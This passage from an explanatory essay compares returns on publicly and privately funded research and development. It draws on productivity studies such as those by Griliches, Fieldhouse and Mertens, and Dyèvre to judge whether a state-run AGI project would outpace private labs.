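# Public and private research and development: the economic evidence on output per dollar, and what it implies for a state-run AGI effort

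## What is being compared: who pays for research, who does it and what it yields

Research and development, "research" for short, is the work of adding to knowledge and turning it into new products and processes. Statisticians sort it into three types. Basic research looks for new knowledge of how things work, applied research looks for new knowledge with a specific practical aim, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process. Governments, companies, universities and charities pay for research, and economists have tried since the 1950s to measure what the money yields.

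People have long asked whether a dollar of research yields more in public or in private hands. The question now matters in practice because some people want a government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) in a project whose budget, staff and direction it controls. Anyone judging that idea will want to know whether such a project would build AGI before the private labs do, and the economics of research seems to offer an answer. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported estimated rates of return in the United States of 140 to 210% on public research and 30 to 70% on private research.

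The public figure describes research that the government paid for, and the government pays many kinds of researchers. Those numbers therefore do not show that state laboratories do better work than companies.

### Funders and performers

The funder of research pays for it, and the performer carries it out. The higher estimate comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They measured federal R&D spending outside defence by funder, so their totals include work that companies, universities and non-profits did with federal money. They find that when Congress raises research budgets, most of the extra work takes place outside the federal agencies. Arnaud Dyèvre, an economist whose study reached a similar conclusion, told Science|Business that the state has mostly put its money into more basic work and is not necessarily better at funding research.

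Five combinations of funder and performer come up again and again:

- In a government laboratory, the state pays and also owns the place where the work happens. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is one, although a contractor runs it for the Department of Energy.
- In contracted research, the state pays and specifies what it wants, and an outside body does the work. Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, in a comment on Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), gave the case of the Atlas and Titan missiles, two competing designs that the US Air Force paid companies to develop.
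- With a university grant, the state pays and academics do the work, usually on questions they proposed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund much of American biomedical research this way.
- A subsidised company chooses and performs its own project while the state bears part of the cost. Britain gave companies £7.6 billion in research tax credits in 2023–24.
- In corporate research, a company pays and performs for its own purposes. Google DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, is an example.

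Private AI labs do corporate research. A state-run AGI effort would resemble the Livermore laboratory or, if the government hired existing labs and directed them closely, the Atlas missile program. University grants belong on neither side of that comparison, but they make up a good part of what economists count as "public research".

### The current figures

The table gives estimates for 2024 in billions of current dollars. They come from *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026), by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government's statistical office for research.

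| Sector | Paid for | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 743.0 | 769.0 |
| Federal government | 185.9 | 81.0 |
| Higher education | 31.8 | 110.3 |
| Non-profit organisations | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| State and local government | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Total | 993.4 | 993.4 |

The federal government paid for more than twice as much research as it carried out, even though NCSES counts contractor-run centres such as Livermore as federal performers. According to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, 43% of federal research money in 2024 went to the government's own laboratories and centres, 31% to universities and 19% to companies. In 1959, companies did 64% of federally funded research. An average return on "public research" since the war therefore covers a mix of performers that has changed a great deal.

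The federal government paid for about two thirds of American research in 1964 and pays for 19% now. It is still the largest funder of basic research, paying for 40% of it, compared with 34% for business. But two thirds of all American research is experimental development, which companies dominate.

Research in laboratories that federal agencies both own and operate came to $52.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to NCSES (2026), and the Department of Defense accounted for 77% of it. So a high return on nondefence spending is weak evidence about these laboratories.

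The 2024 figures are partly based on what companies expected to spend. Comparisons with years before 2023 are also less exact, because some companies have recently excluded spending that did not meet the official definition of research. Some sources give a federal total of $194 billion for fiscal 2024, which is the money agencies committed. The $185.9 billion in the table is an estimate of what the organizations that did the research spent.

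Since then the gap between business and government research spending has widened. Gibson (2026), in *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D*, reports that government research budgets fell by 2.7% after inflation across the OECD in 2025, and by 7.8% in the United States. In the first half of 2026, 60 of the world's largest corporate research spenders spent 13.9% more on research than a year earlier, and the software and computer services companies among them spent 23% more. NCSES estimates that American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research in 2023, more than a third of federal spending on all research that year.

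Enterprises accounted for 77.4% of Chinese research spending in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026), the same share as in the American figures in the table. But the Chinese figure includes companies in which the state holds a controlling stake, so the match doesn't show that the two countries leave the same share of research in private hands. Total spending is also hard to compare. The OECD (2026) puts China slightly ahead of the United States in 2024, at about $1 trillion each, after adjusting for price differences between the countries. At market exchange rates, China spent about half as much as the United States. The adjustment uses prices for the whole economy because no good price index for research exists, which also limits comparisons of output per dollar across countries.

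### What counts as output

"Yield" is as loose a word as "public". A project can do well on one measure of output and badly on the next.

Patents are easy to count. The US patent office granted 326,000 in 2024, and companies received 85% of those that went to American applicants. But patent counts leave out methods that companies keep secret, the best results of weapons laboratories, which are classified, and discoveries that could not be patented, such as general relativity. Richard Nelson, one of the founders of the field, has also argued that the owner of a patent on a scientific finding can stop others from building on it. When that happens, the patent count rises even though scientific progress has slowed.

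Citations, the references that later papers or patents make to earlier ones, come closer to measuring use than counts of papers or patents do, and they can reverse a ranking based on those counts. Authors in China wrote 31% of the world's science and engineering articles in 2024, and authors in the United States wrote 12%. But NCSES finds that in several fields, including computer science, a larger share of American than Chinese articles is heavily cited. Citations leave out unpublished work, though, and a heavily cited result may have no economic value.

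Economists who want to measure the yield of research in money terms usually use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. TFP rises when a discovery lets the same workers and machines produce more, regardless of who gains or whether anyone patented it. But the gains can be slow to appear, and Fieldhouse and Mertens find that the effect of nondefence research on productivity becomes clear only 8 to 15 years after the budget decision. TFP also misses some benefits, since a missile that deters an attack may be worth its full cost without raising TFP.

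The natural measure of the missile project is whether the missile flies, and an AGI project would face the same kind of test. But a working product does not show what the same money could have achieved elsewhere, and a pass-or-fail test leaves out what engineers learned from the versions that failed. Time to completion measures speed but leaves out cost. A sponsor can often get a job finished earlier by paying two teams to attempt it, as the Air Force did with Atlas and Titan. Promised dates are also a poor measure. Hitch observed that companies competing for a contract tend to be optimistic about performance, cost and delivery, and that the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic bids.

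### Private and social returns

The private return on research is the yearly gain per dollar to the party that did it, while the social return is the yearly gain per dollar to everyone, including other firms and users. The difference is mostly spillover, meaning gains to someone other than the funder or performer.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on research and discovers an alloy that withstands great heat. Selling it brings in $8 million a year in extra profit. The engine makers who buy it save $12 million a year beyond what they pay for it. Other metal companies learn from the discovery which family of alloys to try, develop their own versions and gain $20 million a year after their costs. The private return is 8/100, or 8% a year, and the social return is (8 + 12 + 20)/100, or 40% a year. Real estimates need a more careful formula. If the company expects these returns and can earn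 10% on some other investment, it will not fund the research, even though the social return is 40%.

If a government laboratory does the same research less efficiently, for $130 million, and publishes the result, the gains are still $40 million a year and the social return is about 31%. The work was worth paying for, even though the company could have done it for less. Giving the company $20 million would have been better still. That would have reduced the company's own spending to $80 million and raised its private return to 10%, just enough to make the project worthwhile for it, and the total cost would have been $100 million. Public money spent on research can therefore earn a high social return even if the government is bad at doing research.

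The spillovers in the example also depend on openness. If the laboratory classifies the alloy, most of the $32 million disappears, however good the scientists were. Fieldhouse and Mertens find little effect of defence research on productivity, and they give secrecy as one likely reason. A government that regarded AGI as a strategic asset would have the same motive for secrecy.

### Why firms do too little research

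The classic argument for public funding is that a firm like the one in the example, acting sensibly, does less research than would be worthwhile for society, because it weighs the cost against only its own gain and ignores what others would gain. Nelson made this argument for basic research in 1959, and Arrow made it for invention in general in 1962. Arrow gave three causes. First, research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Second, the firm can keep only part of the value, because using knowledge tends to reveal it, staff move to rivals, and buyers cannot judge information before seeing it, by which point they have it for free. Third, letting one more person use an idea costs almost nothing, so any price that rewards the inventor also shuts out people who could have used it. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because its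 results are used mainly in other people's research.

This is of limited help in judging who should do the research. Arrow concluded that government, or some other body that does not answer to profit and loss, should *finance* research, but treated getting efficient work out of whoever receives the money as a separate and hard problem. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) recalls arguing that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research than company laboratories, because they are more used to making their findings public. That argument concerns openness and gives no reason to expect public laboratories to be quicker. Market failure does not prove that public institutions work well, and Nelson came to think it is at best half an explanation of why they exist.

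The argument does not fit AGI well. Corporate AI spending is growing rapidly, so an analyst can hardly cite a shortage of private money as the reason a state project would pull ahead. That growth does not refute the argument, since the best amount for society could be higher still, or could go to different kinds of AI research.

### Output per dollar, total output and speed

A rate of return measures output per dollar. How fast a state-run effort would develop AGI depends on its total output, and so on the size of its budget as well as how well the performer uses it.

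Suppose a private lab spends $10 billion a year and makes one unit of progress per billion, while a state project spends $30 billion a year and makes half a unit per billion. The lab has twice the output per dollar, but the state project makes 15 units of progress a year to the lab's 10. If AGI is 60 units away and both start together, the state project gets there in four years and the lab in six. If the government first needs three years to pass a budget, hire staff and build data centres while the lab is already at work, the state project finishes in year seven, a year after the lab.

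## Turning a productivity estimate into a return per dollar

The example of the lab and the state project assumed how much progress a billion dollars buys, but economists have to estimate this from data. For research done in companies, most of them treat past research as capital, like machinery, and estimate how much more a firm or industry produces when it has more of this capital.

### From elasticity to return

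The method starts from a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs behind it. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, survey half a century of this work. Leaving out knowledge that comes from other firms, their standard equation is

Y = A × C^α × L^β × K^γ

Here Y is output, C is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, L is labour, and A is everything else that affects productivity. K is research capital, the stock of past research spending less what has become obsolete. Economists calculate it by taking last year's stock, subtracting a fraction for obsolescence (usually 15%) and adding new research spending.

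The exponent γ is the elasticity of output with respect to research capital. If γ is 0.06, a firm with 1% more research capital produces 0.06% more with the same workers and machines. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a sum, so an economist with data on enough firms can estimate γ by regression.

An elasticity relates one percentage to another, though, and a funder wants to know about dollars. By definition γ = (ΔY/Y) ÷ (ΔK/K), where Δ means a small change. Rearranging gives

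ΔY/ΔK = γ × Y/K

The return per dollar is the extra yearly output from one more dollar of research capital. It equals the elasticity times the ratio of output to research capital.

For example, a company that spends $30 million a year on research, and loses 15% of its research capital to obsolescence each year, will eventually have $200 million of research capital, the level at which the yearly loss equals the yearly spending. If its output is $1 billion a year and the elasticity of output with respect to research capital is 0.06, another $2 million of research capital (1%) adds $600,000 a year to output (0.06%), a return of 30% a year. But 15% of the new capital also goes out of date each year, so the net return is 15%.

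Suppose that knowledge in this industry actually becomes obsolete at 30% a year. Research capital is then only $100 million, the gross return is 60% and the net return is 30%. Hall and colleagues explain that the assumed rate of obsolescence hardly affects the estimated elasticity but greatly affects the return, so the regression does not reveal a wrong assumption. Published estimates of the rate range from about 10% to 36%.

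Hall and colleagues survey studies whose elasticities range from 0.01 to 0.25 and centre on about 0.08, and they put the likely return at 20 to 30%. When the data come from individual firms, this is a private return, since Y is the firm's own output.

### Splitting research capital by funder

To compare public and private funding, economists split a firm's or industry's research by who paid for it and estimate an effect for each part. In 1974 Terleckyj did this for 20 American manufacturing industries, using research spending from 1958. He found a return of 37% on company-funded research and essentially zero on federally funded research.

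*Returns to Research and Development Expenditures in the Private Sector* (Griliches 1998, first published in 1980) was the first study to cover nearly all large firms doing industrial research. It used data for 1957–65 on 883 manufacturers that accounted for 91% of the research done in American industry. The overall elasticity was about 0.07, and research capital was 0.26 of value added (sales less purchased materials), so the return was 0.07/0.26, or 27%. Griliches calls this an "excess" return because it comes on top of the normal return to the firms' researchers and laboratories, which were already counted in the figures for labour and capital.

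His figures by industry, with rounded elasticities, show where the low returns were:

| Industry | Elasticity | Research capital ÷ value added | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and petroleum | 0.10 | 0.23 | 43% |
| Metals and machinery | 0.10 | 0.23 | 43% |
| Motor vehicles | 0.05 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Electrical equipment | 0.05 | 0.60 | 8% |
| Aircraft and missiles | 0.05 | 1.40 | 4% |
| All others | 0.04 | 0.09 | 44% |

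Aircraft and electrical equipment received the most federal money of any industries. Aircraft makers had the same elasticity as car makers, but their return was much lower because they held almost nine times as much research capital per dollar of value added, and the government had paid for 72% of it.

If the federal part did nothing for these firms, the whole gain can be credited to the 28% that the companies paid for. The return is then 0.05/(1.40 × 0.28), or 13%. The same calculation for electrical equipment, where companies paid for 65%, also gives 13%. That is still far below the return in the other industries, so even if the federal part had no effect, something was also holding down the return on company money.

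Griliches tested directly whether company funding did more for productivity growth than public funding, and found no evidence that it did. He suggested that, within a company, it may well be that "a dollar is a dollar". Six years later, however, he summarised the study as finding lower returns to public research, and Hall and colleagues also list it that way.

*Productivity, R&D, and Basic Research at the Firm Level in the 1970s* (Griliches 1998, first published in 1986) found that, among firms with equal research capital, those that had paid for more of it themselves were more productive. The data covered about 1,000 of the largest American manufacturers, with growth rates for 1966–77. The estimates imply that a company research dollar counted for 50 to 180% more than a federal one, which makes a federal dollar worth 36 to 67% of a company dollar. Growth in total research also explained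 productivity slightly better than growth in company-funded research alone, which should not happen if federal money contributes nothing.

Sveikauskas (2007) gives the most pessimistic reading in *R&D and Productivity Growth*, a review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. He puts the private return on company-funded research at 25% and the social return at 65%, but the return on many forms of public research near zero. For federally funded research inside firms, he relies most on a 1991 study by Lichtenberg and Siegel. They used a large sample of American firms, adjusted each firm's output for price changes in all the industries where it produced, and found that federal research did not improve industrial productivity. Sveikauskas makes exceptions for several programs, including the National Institutes of Health and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

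Hall and colleagues count 15 studies that found a lower or less significant return on public research, and two more that found a negative return. They also note French studies that found high returns on government research in firms with large research budgets and a sizeable government market.

The American firm studies compare research that companies do under government contract with research that companies fund themselves. They do not measure how well a government laboratory such as Livermore performs.

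### Why the gap may mislead

The worst problem is how statisticians measure what the government buys. Space exploration has no market price, so national accounts measure its output by staff time and spending on equipment. Griliches (1998), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, first published in 1979, points out that this measure is the same whether the mission succeeds or fails. Statisticians also use cost indices to adjust defence purchases for inflation. If research doubles the range of a radar set that costs the same to build, recorded output does not change, so measured productivity does not rise.

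Griliches illustrates a related problem with an improved photographic film. An industry initially sells 8,000 rolls at $1 each, which is also the cost of making each one. If NASA invents the better film and licenses it freely, competition keeps the price at $1 and sales rise to 10,000 rolls. Revenue and costs both rise by a quarter, so measured productivity does not change. If a private inventor patents the film instead, the inventor sells 5,000 rolls at about $5 each, while other customers keep buying 3,000 rolls of the old film. Costs are still $8,000 but revenue is about $28,000, so measured productivity rises by 250%. The public gains more from the same invention when it is licensed freely.

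Prices can also distort estimates for private research. Hall and colleagues describe a comparison of American industries over 1973–89 that found a 35.7% return on research. Computers were the only industry whose official prices accounted for better quality, and excluding them lowered the return to 13.4%. Correcting the figures for semiconductors and medicines, with computers still excluded, raised it to 34.8%. Defence had no such correction. If a government built AGI and kept it for military use, productivity statistics would miss most of its value in the same way.

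Cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays a contractor's costs plus a fee, hide gains even in the company's own accounts. If the Air Force pays $100 million in costs and an $8 million fee for a missile design, the company books $108 million of revenue against $100 million of costs, however good the design is. Griliches argues that a regression can therefore detect only what the company learned from the work and then used in its other business. If he is right, the discount on federal money should be strongest where federal contracts are concentrated. When he estimated it separately for 19 industries, it was statistically significant in only four. Aircraft and electronics fit his explanation, but oil and rubber fit it less well.

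A firm-level study leaves out the gains that go to other firms, whether the research is privately or federally funded. These gains may be larger for federal research if contractors have less right to keep the results to themselves. Griliches offered this as a reason for the low returns in aircraft and electrical equipment. But gains to rivals in the same industry should show up in figures for whole industries, and Terleckyj's industry-level figures still showed a federal return of zero. Either the gains went outside the industry or the pricing problem hid them.

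Some of the gains from public research pass through private research, and the regressions understate the return on public money by design because they hold company research constant. If the National Institutes of Health discover how a disease works, drug companies must spend heavily to turn the discovery into a medicine, and this method attributes the medicine to the companies. Sveikauskas defends it as a way to avoid counting the same growth twice. That is reasonable for national accounts, but someone deciding whether to fund the institutes wants to know everything that follows from the money, including the company research it sets off. Fieldhouse and Mertens, and Dyèvre, try to measure that broader effect.

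An estimate may also be low because research takes time to pay off. Griliches added up each firm's research from 1957 to 1962 and compared the total with its value added in 1963. Research from 1960 that took 15 years to pay off would raise research capital in that comparison but add nothing to output. Hall and colleagues cite a delay of 1.2 to 2.5 years before a company earns its first revenue from research, and of 10 to 30 years before basic science raises productivity in industry. If delay is the problem, the estimate should rise as the economist allows for longer delays, but a short sample doesn't cover enough years to check. Delay is a more plausible explanation for basic research than for contracts with firms, because about three quarters of industrial research at the time was development, which pays off quickly when it succeeds.

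Finally, governments often take on problems because companies won't. Hall and colleagues note that public money goes to riskier work and to fields such as defence and health. They also cite evidence that so much federal money went into aircraft and communications that the best opportunities there ran out. If so, every R&D dollar in those industries should earn less, including the companies' own, which fits the 13% figures above. The low return would then be real, but it would reflect the choice of problem rather than the quality of the work.

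The same reasoning suggests that the private estimates are too high, because companies spend most where the prospects are good. Nelson objects, as Sveikauskas reports, that these regressions attribute the effects of good opportunities to research spending. Taken literally, they imply that the timber industry would improve as fast as the computer industry if it spent the same share of its revenue on research. Sveikauskas adds that a new product also needs a pilot plant, trained workers and a sales force, and that some of the return credited to research is due to them.

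### What remains of the gap

No study corrects for all of these faults at once, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap would remain. The best-supported finding is that a federal dollar adds less to the sales and profits of the company that spends it than the company's own dollar does, perhaps a third to two thirds as much. That is roughly what one should expect when the government, as the customer, pays for the work and takes the product.

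A social return near zero is much harder to defend, because the data could not have captured most of what the government was buying. The true return may still have been low. Sveikauskas objects to statisticians who assign public research a return by assumption, and he is right that the burden of proof lies with them. Some of the money may also have been wasted. Hall and colleagues think firms are probably less efficient when they spend public money, but they don't estimate how much less.

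### How far the results depend on method

*The fruits of R&D* (Donselaar and Koopmans, 2016) is a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies and examines why they differ. It covers 1,214 elasticities from 38 studies. Among studies of American firms alone, the average elasticity ranges from 0.02 to 0.12. For the company in the worked example, which has five dollars of output per dollar of research capital, that range implies a gross return of between 11% and about 60%. Subtracting 15% for obsolescence turns the low figure into a loss of about 4%.

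Some of the spread comes from seemingly minor choices, such as whether to account for workers' education. Donselaar and Koopmans find that doing so lowers the elasticity substantially. Firms that do a lot of research employ many graduates, so without this adjustment the estimated effect of research includes what those graduates would have produced anyway. Hall and colleagues report that in French data, accounting for workers' qualifications halved the elasticity in comparisons between firms.

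The evidence on spillovers is weaker still, which matters because the case for public research relies on them. Ugur, Awaworyi Churchill and Luong (2019), in *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, gathered 983 estimates of spillovers and 501 of the effect of a firm's, industry's or country's own research. The median elasticity is 0.070 for spillovers and 0.061 for own research. But the results cluster just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that researchers or journals have held back weaker findings. More than two thirds of the spillover estimates come from data too limited to detect an effect reliably, and the average of the rest is too small to matter in practice. Ugur and colleagues still find large spillovers in OECD countries after adjusting for differences in method.

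Donselaar and Koopmans's best guess for countries outside the G7, the group of seven large rich economies, is an elasticity of 0.06 for business research capital and 0.03 for public research capital. The return per dollar also depends on the size of each stock, so half the elasticity need not mean half the return. Suppose a country has an output of $1,000 billion, business research capital of $120 billion and public research capital of $60 billion. The business return is 0.06 × 1,000/120, or 50%, and the public return is 0.03 × 1,000/60, also 50%. The public figure is less certain because it rests on a few studies whose estimates differ. In the same country, a public elasticity of 0.01 would mean a return of 17%, and one of 0.05 a return of 83%.

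## Measuring what public research adds to the whole economy

Economists study the productivity of the whole economy to capture gains that studies of firms and industries miss, but at that scale it is harder to tell cause from coincidence. American productivity grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s and then slowed, and government research followed a similar pattern. But business research and road building also grew quickly before the slowdown, and a government can afford more research when the economy is booming.

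Recent studies try to get around this with instrumental variables, which are sources of variation in research spending that affect productivity only through that spending. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 is a good candidate. Congress set up the space agency NASA within months and soon multiplied its budget because the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead. That motive had little to do with whether American productivity was about to rise.

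### Sorting budget changes by motive

Fieldhouse and Mertens collected data on research appropriations (the sums Congress authorises an agency to spend) from 1947 to 2019 for five agencies that account for about 90% of federal research spending: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation. Appropriations are better for this purpose than spending because agencies take years to spend the money, and companies may react before the agencies spend it.

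They found 257 cases in which an agency's research budget rose by at least 5% in a year, or fell by at least 2.5%, after inflation. For each one they read presidential speeches, congressional committee reports and newspaper coverage to find out why Congress had made the change. In 46 cases Congress was responding to the short-run state of the economy, as when it gave the NIH extra money in the 2009 stimulus package. They discarded these and kept the changes made for longer-term reasons, such as Sputnik or Nixon's "war on cancer".

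They then used quarterly data from 1948 to 2021 to estimate how far productivity departed from its expected path in the 15 years after each change. They based the expected path on past productivity, public and private research capital, how fully the economy was using its capacity, news about military spending, and share prices in technology, manufacturing and health. Share prices matter because investors who expect a promising technology bid up shares in the companies that stand to gain from it.

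A lot depends on that last control. Sorting by motive deals with booms and recessions, but Congress may also fund a field because it is about to advance quickly. If the NIH got more money because biology had become more promising, some of the later progress would have happened anyway, and the estimate would wrongly include it as an effect of the budget. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge this problem, and they found that using every budget change, whatever the motive, hardly altered the results. So the sorting, the study's most distinctive feature, contributes little to the result, and the causal claim depends on whether the controls capture technological opportunity. When they added more controls, such as patents, interest rates and unemployment, the estimated effect after 15 years ranged from 0.12% to 0.41%, compared with 0.19% in the main version.

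### What follows a budget increase

When nondefence appropriations rise by enough to add 1% to government research capital, TFP ends up about 0.2% higher after 8 to 15 years. The number of researchers rises by as much as 0.5% after 3 to 8 years, and an index of patents weighted by their market value rises by as much as 2% after 7 to 13 years.

Much of the delay comes before the research is done. After a vote in Congress, spending barely changes for the first year and a half and takes about six years to peak. Government research capital peaks after eight to ten years, and an equation in which productivity follows it with no further delay fits the data well. The lag of 8 to 15 years is therefore the time from the vote to a measurable gain across the economy, and it is a poor guide to how long a project needs to reach its own goal. NASA landed people on the moon eight years after Kennedy announced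 the plan, yet increases in its budget took longer to affect productivity than increases at other agencies.

After an increase in federal nondefence research, privately funded research capital also rises, by up to 20 cents for each extra federal dollar. After a defence increase, it rises by up to 85 cents within about five years, but then falls to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. Fieldhouse and Mertens conclude that public and private research complement each other. For defence, this seems to hold only for the first several years.

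Each extra dollar of nondefence research capital is followed by up to $1.46 of new public structures, mostly schools, roads and utilities that state and local governments build. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that university grants help to pay for buildings and that a growing economy needs more infrastructure. But Congress may also have tended to expand research when states were building for other reasons, such as the postwar baby boom. In that case, some of the measured gain would not be due to research.

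To isolate the direct effect of research, they subtract what the new infrastructure probably added to productivity. That leaves an elasticity of about 0.11, compared with 0.15 if infrastructure had no effect. Both figures are below the 0.2% above because the elasticities are fitted to the whole 15-year path, while 0.2% is roughly the productivity gain at the end of it.

### Recalculating the return

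Since the war, government research capital has averaged 6.6% of GDP, with nondefence research making up 3.9 percentage points and defence 2.7. The formula used for a company gives a return of 0.11/0.066, or 167%.

Fieldhouse and Mertens put the elasticity for a 1% rise in nondefence capital alone at about 0.06, and dividing that by the nondefence share of 3.9% gives 154%. It would be a mistake to divide 0.11 by the same share, which gives 282%, because that elasticity describes a 1% rise in *all* government research capital, brought about by nondefence spending.

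Their own figure from the elasticity is 185%. They calculate the ratio in constant 2012 dollars, which makes it about 6%, and 0.11/0.06 is 183%. The remaining difference is rounding. They also estimate the return directly, without using the elasticity, and get 171%. The published range of 140 to 210% covers both methods under different assumptions about infrastructure and about which budget changes to include. It leaves out statistical error, and the 95% confidence interval around the 171% estimate is wider, from 107 to 222%.

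These returns are gross, and subtracting 16% a year for obsolescence lowers the 171% to 155%. The choice of obsolescence rate matters less here than in the earlier company example because the return is so large. The net return is 123% with no obsolescence and 181% with twice the official rate.

Another version of the calculation gives only 85 to 140%. It holds the elasticity of nondefence research capital constant, whereas the main version lets it grow with nondefence research's share of the total. Fieldhouse and Mertens prefer the main version because nondefence capital was tiny in the late 1940s, so small additions were huge percentage increases that distort the constant-elasticity estimate. Their argument is reasonable, but 85% remains possible if it is wrong. The estimates have also fallen since the December 2023 draft, which gave a range of 150 to 300%.

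The biggest statistical weakness is that the results depend heavily on the space race. Budgets have moved in a few large waves, so the 257 changes contain much less information than 257 independent changes would. Without NASA's appropriations, the direct estimate is still 160%, but the confidence interval runs from 62% to 401%. Leaving out a few years around 1960 makes the elasticity only marginally significant.

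Even a very high return on public research has only a small effect on the economy when the spending is small relative to the economy. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised large increases in American research budgets. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, project that productivity would be 0.2 to 0.4% higher after seven years or more if Congress appropriated all of the money.

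### Defence research and secrecy

Fieldhouse and Mertens find that after an increase in defence research budgets, TFP rises somewhat between the second and the eighth year, but the gain then disappears, with no lasting effect within 15 years. Their elasticity estimates for defence range from −0.13 to 0.20, and in one version the confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.39. The data are therefore compatible with defence research lowering productivity, and also with its being more than three times as productive as nondefence research. When they add up government research's contribution to growth, they assume the defence part is zero, which the data don't establish.

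Secrecy is one plausible reason for the weak result from defence research. NASA and the NIH, by contrast, run offices to help companies use their findings. The kind of work may also matter. Up to 66 cents of an extra defence dollar goes to development, while an extra nondefence dollar puts up to 32 cents into basic research and 20 cents into applied research. A better missile casing might have few civilian uses even if the Air Force published the drawings. National data cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of doing mostly development.

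The gains may also take longer than 15 years to appear, as Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest. The internet grew out of a network that the Pentagon's research agency started in 1969, and it changed most businesses only in the 1990s. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite Gross and Sampat, who found that American research programmes in the Second World War contributed to the growth of technology clusters long afterwards. Another study they cite, by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, found gains from defence research in OECD countries.

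This explanation is hard to test. The data end in 2021, so an economist who wants to follow productivity for 30 years can't use any budget change after 1991, and many other things affect productivity over 30 years. If the gains were merely slow, we would expect the estimates to be rising as the fifteenth year approaches. They are falling, but they are so imprecise that this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

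Another reason to distrust the defence estimate is that an increase in defence research brings up to 93 cents of extra nondefence research capital for every defence dollar. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimate, that extra capital should have raised productivity. Either something cancelled the gain, such as the later fall in private research, or the defence estimate is too noisy to show it.

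A classified AGI project would also be secret and consist largely of development. Other companies would learn little from its methods if secrecy explains the defence result, or learn from them late if slow diffusion does. Neither explanation bears on whether the project would build AGI. The navy's research produced missile submarines whether or not it raised productivity in other industries.

### Evidence from firms and patents

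Firm-level data allow many comparisons within the same year, whereas the national data follow one economy through one sequence of budgets. *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2023) uses data on companies listed on North American stock exchanges from 1950 to 2020, matched to 3.1 million patents. Dyèvre counts a patent as public if a government body owns it or if federal money helped pay for the invention, whoever did the work.

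Dyèvre's first instrument relies on the fact that different companies work on technologies close to those of different agencies. A maker of guidance systems is close to NASA, and a drug company is close to the NIH. When the space race raises NASA's budget, the guidance company's field gains more new public research than the drug company's. If companies close to NASA then become more productive than otherwise similar ones, he attributes the difference to the research.

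Wars and space races bring companies orders as well as knowledge, so a company may become more productive because it is busy rather than because of the research. Dyèvre also counts the 1973 oil shock among his sources of variation, although Fieldhouse and Mertens discarded the resulting increase in energy research because the shock affected the economy directly. Dyèvre has more reason to use it, since he compares companies with each other and allows for differences between years and industries. But expensive oil could still have affected companies close to energy technology in ways unrelated to federal research.

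The other instrument comes from the patent office, which assigns applications to examiners more or less at random. Some examiners grant patents more readily than others, so a company whose technological neighbours happen to get lenient examiners will see more patents in its field, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ideas. Because public and private applications are assigned in the same way, Dyèvre can compare their effects on equal terms. But the assignment affects only which inventions get a patent and doesn't change how much research anyone does, so it is an indirect guide to what another dollar of research would achieve.

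The latest draft, from June 2024, estimates that a 1% fall in the public research a company is exposed to lowers its TFP growth by 0.03 to 0.08%. Spillovers from public research are two to three times as powerful as those from private research, and smaller companies gain more from them.

These estimates have changed between versions. Five months earlier, Dyèvre reported an effect of 0.17% and public spillovers three times as powerful as private ones, while slides by Dyèvre (2024) from the same month said "at least twice". Part of the fall from 0.17% probably reflects a change of measure. The June draft still gives 0.17 as the elasticity of value added per worker, which can rise because a company buys more machines, whereas TFP accounts for the machines. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Dyèvre (2024), in *Essays in innovation and growth*, claims only that public spillovers "appear to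 be larger". The direction of the results has stayed the same in every version, so it is more reliable than their size.

Dyèvre also has the best evidence on why public research might spread further. Public patents are more than twice as likely as private ones to draw on scientific publications, even after he controls for differences in research inputs. They are also more likely to open new technological fields, and later patents in a wider range of fields cite them. He infers that the original inventor finds it harder to keep the gains from such ideas.

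Dyèvre's model of the economy attributes about a third of the productivity slowdown to shrinking public research, and Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter of it. By their figures, TFP growth fell from 1.98% a year in 1947–69 to 0.98% in 1970–89, and government research's contribution to that growth fell from 0.48 to 0.25 percentage points. The agreement between the two studies is only limited confirmation, because both use data from the same country and rely on many of the same budget swings.

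### What the moon programme did for local industry

NASA matters here because its budget drives much of the national result and because people who want a big state technology project often cite Apollo. The agency's spending peaked in 1966 at about $51 billion in 2021 dollars, or 4.4% of the federal budget. Private contractors did most of the work, and in 1965 they employed about 90% of the people on its programmes.

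NASA looked for companies that already had the right skills, so simply comparing places with and without NASA contracts would be misleading. To avoid this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out what a country needed to get into space. They then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties already worked on those things. Their resulting measure of who was likely to benefit from the space race did not depend on NASA's own choices. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

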